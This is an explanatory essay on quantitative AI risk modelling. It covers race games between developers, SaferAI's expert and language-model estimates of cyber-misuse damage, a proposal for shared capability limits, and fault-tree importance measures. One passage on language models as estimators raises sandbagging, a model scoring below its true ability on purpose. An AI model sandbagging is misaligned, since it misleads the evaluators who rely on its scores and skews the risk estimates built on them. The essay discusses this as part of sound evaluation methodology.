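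*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known race game for AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will be safe if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus *s*, and the fastest team wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

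With two teams that know each other's capability, the result takes only a few lines to derive. Let the leading team be ahead in capability by Δ. The other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It prefers this to letting the leader win if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest level at which the other team has no reason to overtake:

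$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. Raising enmity to 0.5 increases the chance of disaster to 60 per cent, and then shrinking the lead to 0.1 increases it to 80 per cent. The chance that the leader cuts corners follows from the lead and the enmity, so analysts don't have to estimate it. But nobody knows how to measure enmity between real companies, and the model assumes that every gain in safety slows a team down and that a single winner determines the outcome for everyone.

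Adversarial risk analysis falls between modelling an opponent as a player in a game and modelling it as a chance node. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks advise one actor and model only that actor's choices as decisions. They treat the opponent's goals and beliefs as uncertain and work out what the opponent would do in each case. This gives a probability for the opponent's choice, which they recalculate for each policy the advised actor considers.

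Let *q* be the chance that A cuts corners. B cuts corners if the benefit exceeds a private cost, which the analyst thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that B cuts corners equals the benefit. If B is mainly afraid of falling behind a reckless rival, the benefit might be *q*. The rule lowers *q* from 0.3 to 0.1, so B's probability also falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If B mainly wants to seize a lead that a careful rival leaves open, the benefit might be 0.75 − 1.5*q*, and the same rule raises B's probability from 0.3 to 0.6.

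Before the rule, both versions of B cut corners with probability 0.3, so an analyst could not distinguish them with any amount of data on how often B cuts corners under present conditions. The analyst would learn more from a single occasion when A slowed down and B had to decide what to do.

All these methods need more information than a chance node. The analyst must estimate what each actor wants, what it knows and what it thinks the others want. B may also be trying to predict the analyst's client, who is trying to predict B, and the analyst has to stop this regress somewhere. A game may have several equilibria, with no mathematical way to tell which one people will reach. And a company whose departments disagree may not behave like a single player with consistent goals. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the adversary. This is a fairly cheap way to discover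 moves the analyst has missed, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget between defences.

### When the modeller is the actor

A developer that models the risk from its own product has to decide how to represent itself. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous flaw is discovered after release and will harm people unless the company withdraws the product. If the managers think they are 95 per cent likely to withdraw it, they will estimate the risk of harm at 0.5 per cent. If companies have withdrawn their products in only six of ten comparable cases, an estimate based on that record is 4 per cent, eight times as high.

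The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people should not assign any probability to an option while deciding whether to take it. Spohn argued this in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), and Levi in *Rationality, Prediction, and Autonomous Choice* (1989) and other works.

One of their arguments is that such probabilities have no use. A manager choosing between withdrawing the product and leaving it on sale compares the consequences of each, and the chance that she will withdraw it doesn't enter into the comparison.

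Another argument is that a manager's betting odds on her own decisions don't measure her beliefs about them. Many philosophers define a person's probability for an event by the odds at which she would bet on it. But a manager who bets that the company will withdraw the product can win by ordering the withdrawal, so whether she takes the bet depends on how much she would win and how much she dislikes withdrawing.

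Levi also argued that self-prediction undermines deliberation. To deliberate, the manager must regard both options as open. But if she is certain that she will choose rationally and can already work out which option is better, she must give the other a probability of zero, so it is no longer an option for her.

Rabinowicz answered these arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and Hájek in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). A bet can interfere with many events that people have good beliefs about, so the trouble with betting may show only that bets measure some beliefs poorly. A probability that is useless for one choice can also be useful for another, such as whether to hire more staff in case of a withdrawal. A colleague who has worked with the manager for years can predict what she will do, and it would be odd if the manager could know everything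 the colleague knows and still not form an opinion.

The replies seem stronger when they defend the manager's right to hold such a belief. But Levi and Spohn's point about usefulness still holds, and it matters more for a risk model. A company deciding today whether to release a product should make the release a decision node and compare the risks of releasing and not releasing. It should not enter a lower risk because it is confident that it will behave well.

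A company should treat its own later conduct, such as a withdrawal next year, as a chance node because it isn't making that choice now. Other managers may be in charge by then, and a rival may be close behind. The company should base the probability on what it and similar companies have done, not on what it intends. It can make a withdrawal more likely by binding itself today, for instance by giving an outside body the power to order one.

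Even an honest record of a developer's conduct is valid only for the conditions at the time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also says that Anthropic would expect these figures to change if developers coordinated on slowing down. An analyst who used them to predict Anthropic's conduct under such an agreement would repeat the mistake made with developer B.

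### Where a fixed probability is enough

A chance node is adequate for a forecast under present rules, as long as nobody uses the forecast to choose between policies. It is also adequate when the actor can't see the policy or has no reason to care about it. A hobbyist hacker who attacks whatever software is exposed is much like a random hazard. But an intelligence service might compare five AI companies and steal from the one with the weakest security. If that company improves its security, the service may steal from another instead, so a model with a fixed chance of theft for each company would overstate the benefit.

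Sometimes the actor responds, but not enough to change the decision. In the example with A and B, the rule reduces the overall chance as long as B's probability stays below 0.46. If people who know B well agree that the probability wouldn't rise above 0.4, the analyst can recommend the rule without building a game. Keeping B's probability fixed still overstates the benefit, since at 0.4 the chance that at least one developer cuts corners falls only to 0.46, not to 0.37. This check takes a few minutes, and analysts should probably do it before they try a more elaborate model.

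### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the aim is to preserve humanity's control over its own future. The limits could rise over time, but only after developers showed that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, took the proposal to mean that there would be no limits.

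An analyst using chance nodes might give each of four rival developers an independent 0.8 chance of keeping to such a limit, which makes the chance that all four do 0.41. But OpenAI argues for shared rules on the ground that cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. It reports that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". If that argument is right, each developer's conduct depends on what the others do, and fixed, independent probabilities leave out this dependence, which is the reason for having an agreement.

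An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is a small piece of evidence that developers respond to each other. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested this, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, and published OpenAI's own scores. Developers rarely release such data, so an analyst working from past conduct would have given Anthropic a low chance of doing the same. About two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described this as responding in kind. But publishing scores is a much smaller concession than stopping a training run, so the exchange is only weak evidence that Anthropic would keep to a limit if OpenAI did.

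A small game shows what else an analyst would need to know. Two developers choose at the same time whether to keep to the limit, and the table gives one developer's payoff in invented units:

| | The rival keeps to the limit | The rival exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| This developer keeps to the limit | 3 | 0 |
| This developer exceeds it | 2 if cautious, 4 if ambitious | 1 |

If both developers are cautious, there is an equilibrium in which both keep to the limit and another in which both exceed it. A cautious developer keeps to the limit only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. An ambitious developer exceeds the limit whatever its rival does.

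Neither developer knows which kind the other is, so this is a case for adversarial risk analysis. If each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other is cautious, cautious developers trust each other enough to comply, and the chance that both keep to the limit is 36 per cent. If each thinks the chance is only 40 per cent, cautious developers exceed the limit too, and the chance that both comply drops to zero. A modest drop in trust can therefore lead both developers to exceed the limit, even when both would have preferred to keep to it.

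Suppose an inspector detects half of all breaches and the penalty is 3, so that exceeding the limit reduces a developer's payoff by 1.5 on average. If its rival complies, an ambitious developer now gets 2.5 for exceeding the limit and 3 for complying. If its rival exceeds the limit, it gets −0.5 for exceeding it too and 0 for complying. Both kinds of developer now do better by complying, whatever they expect of each other. In this game, the checks and penalties that Altman and Brockman left open determine whether the agreement works. A model that gave each developer a fixed 0.8 chance would show no benefit from adding them.

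Developers could also comply with the limit while improving their models in ways it doesn't measure. Perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code, and that a limit on perplexity would push developers to do more of this training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity has risen about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier (range 35 to 75 per cent). If that rate continued, two years under the limit would bring about as much progress as one year without it.

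The 52 per cent comes from a period without a limit, when developers could improve both stages of training. Ivanov thinks the figure might not hold if developers could make progress only through later training and extra computing time. They would then put more money into both, so progress could well be faster than the estimate implies. An analyst who entered 52 per cent as a constant would treat the whole industry as a chance node.

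Publishing the scores could itself add to the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Pachocki thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this concern. That may be true if developers reach an agreement, but if they don't, the published scores will have made it easier to race.

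A useful model of the proposal would therefore treat inspections and penalties as decision nodes and calculate the developers' compliance from a range of possible payoffs. It can keep chance nodes for whether an inspector notices a breach and whether an AI model above the limit turns out to be dangerous. If OpenAI built the model of the proposal, signing the agreement would be a decision, but OpenAI would have to predict whether it would still keep to the limit two years later with a rival ahead of it. The September pause is one of the few pieces of evidence it has for that prediction.

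## Estimating the probabilities

Most of the probabilities in the published models come from the judgement of one or two people, and those in the small examples are made up. SaferAI has published one of the most detailed procedures for estimating them better, and has applied it to cyberattacks, where there are statistics on past damage and tests of what AI models can do. Racing and policy have neither, so their probabilities are harder to estimate.

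### From a scenario to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has six steps. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into parts, and estimate each part for attackers who don't use AI. They then choose tests that indicate how capable an AI model is, ask experts how a model of a given capability would change each part, and combine the answers. The parts fit together like this:

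$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there, because an attacker has to complete them all. SaferAI estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each makes, because AI could bring in new criminals and let existing ones work faster.

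In a hypothetical case, 50 gangs each make 40 attempts a year, 10 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The baseline damage is $100 million a year. With AI, 60 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 12 per cent succeed, and each success costs $550,000. None of the four figures has risen by more than a quarter, but the total has almost doubled, to $198 million.

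For the baseline, SaferAI relies on incident reports and on statistics from governments and security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. These data are weak because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The share of attempts that succeed is therefore especially hard to estimate.

### What the experts answer

SaferAI measures an AI model's capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises of the kind used in competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model has to find, exploit or repair. SaferAI ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five from each benchmark to represent levels of capability.

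The experts then consider a hypothetical AI model that can solve a given task more than nine times in ten, but no harder task that reliably. They estimate how likely a particular kind of attacker with full access to that model would be to succeed at a particular step. For the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage, they estimate quantities instead of probabilities. Because the estimates are for a level of capability and not a named product, analysts can reuse them for a new model by looking up its benchmark scores.

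SaferAI collects the answers with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. They then discuss their main disagreements in a workshop, where experienced forecasters question their reasoning, and afterwards answer again alone. They don't have to agree, and SaferAI combines the second set of answers.

For each estimate, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess. The expert also says how confident they are, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

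A computer fits a curve to these numbers. For quantities it uses a PERT distribution, which has a lower end *a*, an upper end *b* and a most likely value *m*. Its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If the curve for the number of gangs runs from 10 to 120 and the most likely value is 20, the mean is 35. An analyst who asked only for a best guess would understate the mean by more than 40 per cent.

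The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every part from that expert's curves, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids the mixing that lowered the average in Bates's survey.

SaferAI makes two simplifying assumptions here that probably lower the result. It leaves out the leak term for unlisted routes to success, and it treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. For example, if AI is equally likely to help a little (100 attackers, each succeeding with probability 0.02) or a lot (500 attackers, each succeeding with probability 0.1), the average number of successes is 26. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives only 18.

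The spread of the simulation's results reflects the experts' uncertainty about average yearly damage, but not how much actual damage varies from year to year. If everyone agrees that an attack costing $10 billion succeeds once in ten years on average, expected damage is $1 billion a year, and the simulated probability that it exceeds $2 billion is zero. But the chance that actual damage exceeds $2 billion in any given year is about 10 per cent. SaferAI recommends modeling such extreme losses separately.

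### Would a reviewer notice a wrong number?

A cybersecurity specialist reviews every baseline scenario. To test one of these reviewers, SaferAI gave him a scenario about ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that contained twelve probabilities. SaferAI had deliberately made three of them wrong and rewritten the reasons for them to match.

| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
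|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high"; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting files worth stealing | 90% | 25% | Would not be a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three, and each time his view was closer to the original estimate. This is encouraging, but SaferAI had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, so he was probably more suspicious than usual. The published log covers only the three altered steps, so readers can't tell how often he objected to the unaltered ones.

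Two of his objections were also mild, and mild objections can leave a large error in the result. Falsifying only the first two estimates would raise the calculated chance of completing these three steps from 32 per cent to 69 per cent (0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9). If SaferAI had accepted his 60 per cent for the first step but kept the falsified estimate for the second, the result would still have been 49 per cent.

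In the test, he agreed more with SaferAI's original figures than with the false ones, but the original figures could be wrong too. SaferAI warns in its notes on all three steps that the source material is weak.

### Results for nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios. Attackers range from level 1 (amateur hackers) to level 5 (the most capable states). The last column shows how expected yearly damage differs from the baseline when attackers have full use of the best AI of October 2025.

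| Attack | Attacker level | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Higher, with the largest rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small businesses | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large businesses | 3 | Lower |
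| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. SaferAI also estimated the damage if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks, and found much higher risks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

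The two decreases are probably misleading. One reason given for them was that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But the ranges also became narrower and more symmetrical than in the baseline, which can lower the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. In the gang example, a range from 10 to 120 gave a mean of 35. If the most likely value stays at 20 but the range shrinks to between 15 and 30, the mean falls to 21. The model's estimate of the number of gangs would then be 40 per cent lower, although nobody had given a reason to expect fewer.

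SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It considers them better suited to showing directions and setting priorities, such as which step of an attack defenders should study first. The estimates leave out any new defences that companies might adopt in response, including ones that use AI. They are also already old. In October 2025 the best AI models solved 55 per cent of Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench tasks. Models have improved so much since then that the higher estimates, which assume an AI that solves every task, may now be more accurate.

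Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten parts at five levels of capability, which meant providing 50 sets of numbers and reasons, and then do it all a second time. This took weeks or months.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, especially when the hypothetical AI was more capable. SaferAI also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew that most colleagues thought otherwise. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. The simulation weights all experts equally, so such mistakes affect the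 result as much as careful answers do.

### Language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI got its estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, which answered as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. SaferAI told the model to analyse the benchmark task, set a plausible range, criticise its own estimate and then give a final figure. It also told the model that it had been overconfident in the past.

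SaferAI ran several tests of AI estimators:

- From a description of a Cybench task, they could estimate roughly how long the fastest human team had needed.
- They generally gave attackers a better chance when the hypothetical AI could solve harder tasks, and their estimates changed sensibly when SaferAI made the attackers stronger or the defences weaker.
- Their trends and reasons closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.
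- When SaferAI used two benchmarks for similar skills, the two sets of estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

The last result shows consistency, not accuracy. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too light is consistent as well.

In the ransomware scenario, the AI estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. The AI estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 per cent. The estimated increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

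Such a large gap can arise because the estimates are multiplied together. If an AI estimator rates each of seven steps 6 per cent less likely than people do, its estimate of the chance of completing all of them is about a third lower. If it also halves the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage, its total is about a twelfth of theirs. The two groups can therefore agree closely on the steps of an attack and still reach very different totals, because the quantities are so uncertain. Nobody knows which group was nearer the truth, but if the people were, the AI-based results for the other scenarios are probably too low.

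Asking an AI to estimate AI risk is also somewhat circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 set the October 2025 level on Cybench, so for that level a model was estimating how much a model like itself would help criminals. If it is wrong about its own abilities, its estimates will be wrong too. The five invented experts don't solve this, because they are all the same model and share its errors, and their answers varied less than those of the nine people.

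A model might also score below its true ability on a benchmark, either on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Every estimate tied to that benchmark would then be too low. SaferAI expects this possibility to add more uncertainty than any other source once analysts include it. If the same model both takes the test and supplies the estimates, a single fault in the model can distort both the score and the estimates.

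One human specialist reviewed all the AI's estimates for implausible values. But people who see an estimate tend to stay close to it, a problem SaferAI acknowledges in its reviews of the baseline. AI estimators are still useful for a quick first draft, since the nine scenarios need thousands of estimates. Before relying on them further, analysts should test them on questions with known answers, as SaferAI also recommends.

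### Bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* takes a less precise approach, meant for unprecedented events. Assessors choose one band for how likely a scenario is and another for how bad it would be. Each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The six severity bands start at one death or $10 million in damage and end at 500 million deaths. A table then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

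An expert who can't defend 0.3 per cent against 0.4 per cent may still defend "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". Probability bands also make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement. But the uncertainty grows quickly when an assessor combines them. If three steps in a row each have a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the chance of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

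Probability bands work worst for upstream conditions. The highest band runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, and the chance of intense racing or of a weak law probably lies in it. In the example with three safeguards, raising the chance of intense racing from 10 to 100 per cent increases the chance of harm from 0.4 to 3.8 per cent, but an assessor would record the same band for racing in both cases. It seems better to use the bands for rare final outcomes and to estimate upstream conditions more finely.

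### Writing the story and pricing it separately

SaferAI's procedure starts from kinds of attack that have already happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) focus more on disasters that nobody has thought of. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a regular exercise for AI, modelled on one that the US government already runs on terrorism. The government sends insurers a detailed scenario, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks how much they would lose. In the AI version, one organisation would write a detailed scenario of a catastrophe. Separate underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. The organisation would add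 the result to a running total, publish it and write another scenario.

The benefit is simple to calculate. Let λ be the yearly frequency of an event that has been imagined but hasn't happened, ξ its average cost, and π the chance that an analyst would have thought of it without the exercise. That analyst's average error is

$$(\pi - 1) \times \lambda \times \xi$$

An event that happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of it would understate the yearly risk by $150 million on average.

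This calculation assumes that the underwriters' errors are random and cancel out, though Carpenter and colleagues accept that there is no "reality check" on an imagined loss. If the underwriters instead estimated that the event happens once in 20 years, they would overstate the risk by $1.8 billion a year, twelve times the error that the exercise was meant to correct. Carpenter and colleagues argue that keeping the writers and the underwriters apart reduces this danger, because an underwriter who didn't write a frightening story is freer to call it very unlikely. That is plausible, but underwriters normally learn from insurance claims, and nobody has filed any for these events.

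The terrorism exercise is also only a partial precedent, because insurers mainly use it to estimate losses, not the likelihood of the attack. A detailed scenario makes the losses easier to estimate but complicates estimating the probability. Underwriters need to know whether they are pricing one specific attack or a broader class of attacks, because a bomb on that corner in Atlanta on one particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, while a similar bomb somewhere in the country within ten years is much more likely.

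The most useful part of the proposal for upstream conditions may be that a good story should include a point where somebody could have prevented the catastrophe by acting differently. An analyst could write two versions of the same story, one with the developer months ahead of its rivals and one with a rival close behind, and give each to different underwriters. The difference between their estimates would show how much they think racing matters, although it would still be an opinion.

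### What evidence there is for racing and policy

The nine cyber models have no variable for racing or policy. They assume that attackers can use all of an AI's dangerous abilities, because determined people can still get around the safeguards on even the best AI models. SaferAI suggests that later versions could include the probability that an attacker gains access to these abilities. That would be a natural place to connect upstream conditions such as racing and policy.

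In the invented case with the gangs, AI raised yearly damage from $100 million to $198 million. If developers rush and build weak safeguards, attackers might get full access with probability 0.9, and expected damage would be 100 + 0.9 × 98, or about $188 million. With careful developers, the probability might be 0.4 and the expected damage about $139 million. The probability of access multiplies only the extra $98 million because the gangs did $100 million of damage without AI.

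Outside testers can measure how often they get past a model's safeguards, which gives analysts evidence for part of this chain. But no benchmark measures how much racing weakens those safeguards, so analysts have to look for evidence in what companies do.

The same question format can help if it refers to something observable. For example, experts could estimate how likely a company is to cut its planned testing time by more than half if a rival releases a system as good as the company's best one. "How much does racing increase risk?" is too vague. Experts could give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a confidence level, as they do for cyberattacks.

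Company records could then replace some of the opinion. Suppose a company cut its tests short before four of five launches under intense competition. An analyst who started with no view about how often this happens, and treated the launches as comparable, could be 90 per cent sure that the rate is between 42 and 94 per cent. If the record were 40 out of 50, the range would narrow to about 69 to 87 per cent. The analyst can learn something even from five launches, but few companies launch major systems often enough to produce fifty comparable cases. The record is also weak evidence of how companies would behave under new rules.

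Policy is easier to estimate in one respect, because whether a law is in force is public. For a pending law, forecasters can estimate the chance that it passes by a certain date and later check the forecast against the outcome. A law's effect is harder to estimate because it depends on how strictly the regulator enforces the law and how companies respond. Analysts should therefore ask experts about passage, enforcement and response separately, since a single figure for "effective regulation" would hide which of the three an expert doubts.

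Some useful evidence may not be public. A developer can measure how much AI speeds up its own research, for example, but outsiders know only what it chooses to publish.

Such a figure would matter for a model of racing. If two years of progress took only one, people would have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability, unless AI sped up safety work just as much. An analyst without access to the company's data has to guess the speed-up and put a wide range around it.

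Competition can affect the evidence as well as the risk. The more a company's methods speed up its work, the more its rivals could learn from the details, and the stronger its reason to withhold them. Analysts who use only published data may therefore know least about the companies where acceleration matters most. As a partial solution, independent evaluators with access to internal company data could fill in the relevant probability tables, using ranges, and publish those entries without the underlying evidence. Outsiders would have to trust the evaluators' judgement, but they could calculate its implications.

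## Reading off which change would lower the risk

Once an analyst has filled in the probabilities, they can change one and recalculate the risk. In the example with three safeguards (tests, an outside review and monitoring), harm has a probability of 0.0075 per system. Here are three possible improvements:

| Change | Risk of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0075 |
| Halve one safeguard's failure rate, with and without intense racing | 0.0038 |
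| Halve the chance of intense racing, from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.0038 |
| Make one safeguard immune to racing, so that it fails 5 per cent of the time in either case | 0.0008 |

Nearly all of the risk comes from cases where racing is intense and all three safeguards fail. The probability of such a case is a product, so halving any factor halves it. Immunity reduces it more because it cuts one factor tenfold, from 0.5 to 0.05.

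Immunity lowers that safeguard's overall failure rate from 14 to 5 per cent. If the company reached the same 5 per cent by improving the safeguard equally in all conditions, the risk would be 0.0027, more than three times the risk with immunity. The risk therefore depends on when a safeguard fails as well as how often. A company needs at least one safeguard that still works when the others are weakest, such as a review by an outside body whose budget and deadlines the company doesn't control.

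Even partial immunity lowers the risk more than either halving, as long as the safeguard fails less than about a quarter of the time under intense racing. But the table leaves out costs, and cutting the chance of racing tenfold would also bring the risk down to 0.0008. The result also assumes that, given the state of racing, the immune safeguard fails independently of the others. That may not hold for outside reviewers who rely on the company's own test results, since they could miss the same flaws.

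The ranking also assumes that racing does harm only through its effect on the three safeguards. Suppose intense racing opens a second route to harm, such as theft of the model, with probability 0.05, and none of the safeguards can block it. Before any change, the risk is then 0.0172. Halving the chance of racing lowers it to 0.0086, but making one safeguard immune to racing lowers it only to 0.0107.

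### Importance measures

Engineers have standard measures for ranking the events in a fault tree. Let *Q* be the probability of the top event, *Q*(*i* occurs) its probability if event *i* is certain, and *Q*(no *i*) its probability if *i* is impossible. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, gives these definitions, among others:

$$\text{Birnbaum} = Q(i \text{ occurs}) - Q(\text{no } i)$$

$$\text{Risk achievement worth} = \frac{Q(i \text{ occurs})}{Q} \qquad \text{Risk reduction worth} = \frac{Q}{Q(\text{no } i)}$$

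$$\text{Fussell-Vesely} = P(\text{a minimal cut set containing } i \text{ has occurred} \mid \text{top event})$$

The fault tree for the hurried company had a 3 per cent chance of harm and two minimal cut sets, one with short tests and one with a manager's override. Its four basic events score as follows:

| Event | Birnbaum | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth | Fussell-Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
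| Dangerous flaw | 0.148 | 5.0 | no limit | 1 |
| No timely withdrawal | 0.074 | 2.5 | no limit | 1 |
| Tests too short | 0.072 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.81 |
| Override | 0.056 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

Short tests and overrides have the same risk achievement worth because either is enough to defeat testing. But short tests are three times as likely, so preventing them reduces the risk much more. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends risk reduction worth for choosing what to improve, and risk achievement worth for choosing what to keep in good order.

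Authors define Fussell-Vesely (FV) differently. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) converts FV into risk reduction worth with the formula 1/(1 − FV), which is exact only if FV means the fraction of the risk that would disappear without the event. For short tests, the formula gives 5.3 instead of 3.7 because their FV of 0.81 includes cases in which a manager also overrode a failed test.

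Some of these measures can't rank redundant safeguards. In the three-safeguard example, harm requires the flaw and all three failures, so there is only one minimal cut set. Each of its four events has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1 and an unlimited risk reduction worth. Racing isn't in the cut set, but an analyst can switch it off in the network. The risk then falls to 0.00004, so racing has a risk reduction worth of about 200.

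In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the US nuclear regulator about other limits of these measures. Plants used different cut-offs for rating a component as highly significant, such as a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.1, and nobody knew how these cut-offs related to the risk of an accident. Measures for single components can also understate the importance of a group. In the company example, dropping one safeguard roughly doubles the risk, but dropping all three makes it 40 times as high.

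The committee preferred to calculate a decision's effect on the risk directly wherever possible. Most published models of AI risk are small enough for that, so analysts can use importance measures to find promising changes and then calculate the effect of each one.

### Sensitivity analysis and value of information

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result depends on numbers that nobody knows well. In its simplest form, the analyst moves one input *x* from a low to a high plausible value, keeps the others fixed, and records the swing:

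$$\text{swing} = Q(x_{\text{high}}) - Q(x_{\text{low}})$$

For the three-safeguard example, with invented ranges, the swings are:

| Input | Range | Risk of harm | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each safeguard under intense racing | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.0017 to 0.0206 | 0.0190 |
| Chance of intense racing | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.0038 to 0.0150 | 0.0112 |
| Chance of a dangerous flaw | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.0050 to 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
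| Failure rate of each safeguard without intense racing | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.0075 to 0.0077 | 0.0002 |

A tornado graph shows the swings as bars, with the longest at the top. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) uses such graphs to study what stops small businesses from adopting stricter computer security. Cheaper security measures would reduce the financial barriers most, followed by larger budgets, while better budget estimates would hardly help.

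The swings depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and moving one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* analyzes its nine cyber models with a measure that compares the whole distribution of the risk before and after fixing one input. The number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage all contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single study would resolve the uncertainty in the total risk.

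A ranking of precautions can be more stable than the estimate of the risk. Across every range in the table, making one safeguard immune remains the best of the three changes, although the risk varies more than tenfold. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point that separate models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same best intervention.

A large swing doesn't by itself make an input worth studying. Value of information measures how much better a decision would be if the decision-maker learned *x* before choosing an action *a*:

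$$\text{value of information} = \min_a E[\text{loss}(a, x)] - E\left[\min_a \text{loss}(a, x)\right]$$

Suppose a ministry can either halve the chance of racing or make one safeguard immune, at the same cost, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the second route through theft exists. The average risk is 0.0062 if it acts on racing and 0.0058 if it makes the safeguard immune, so it chooses the safeguard. If it could first find out whether the route exists, the average risk would be 0.0047. Finding out would therefore lower the risk by 0.0011 per system, which is worth about $1.1 million if the harm would cost $1 billion.

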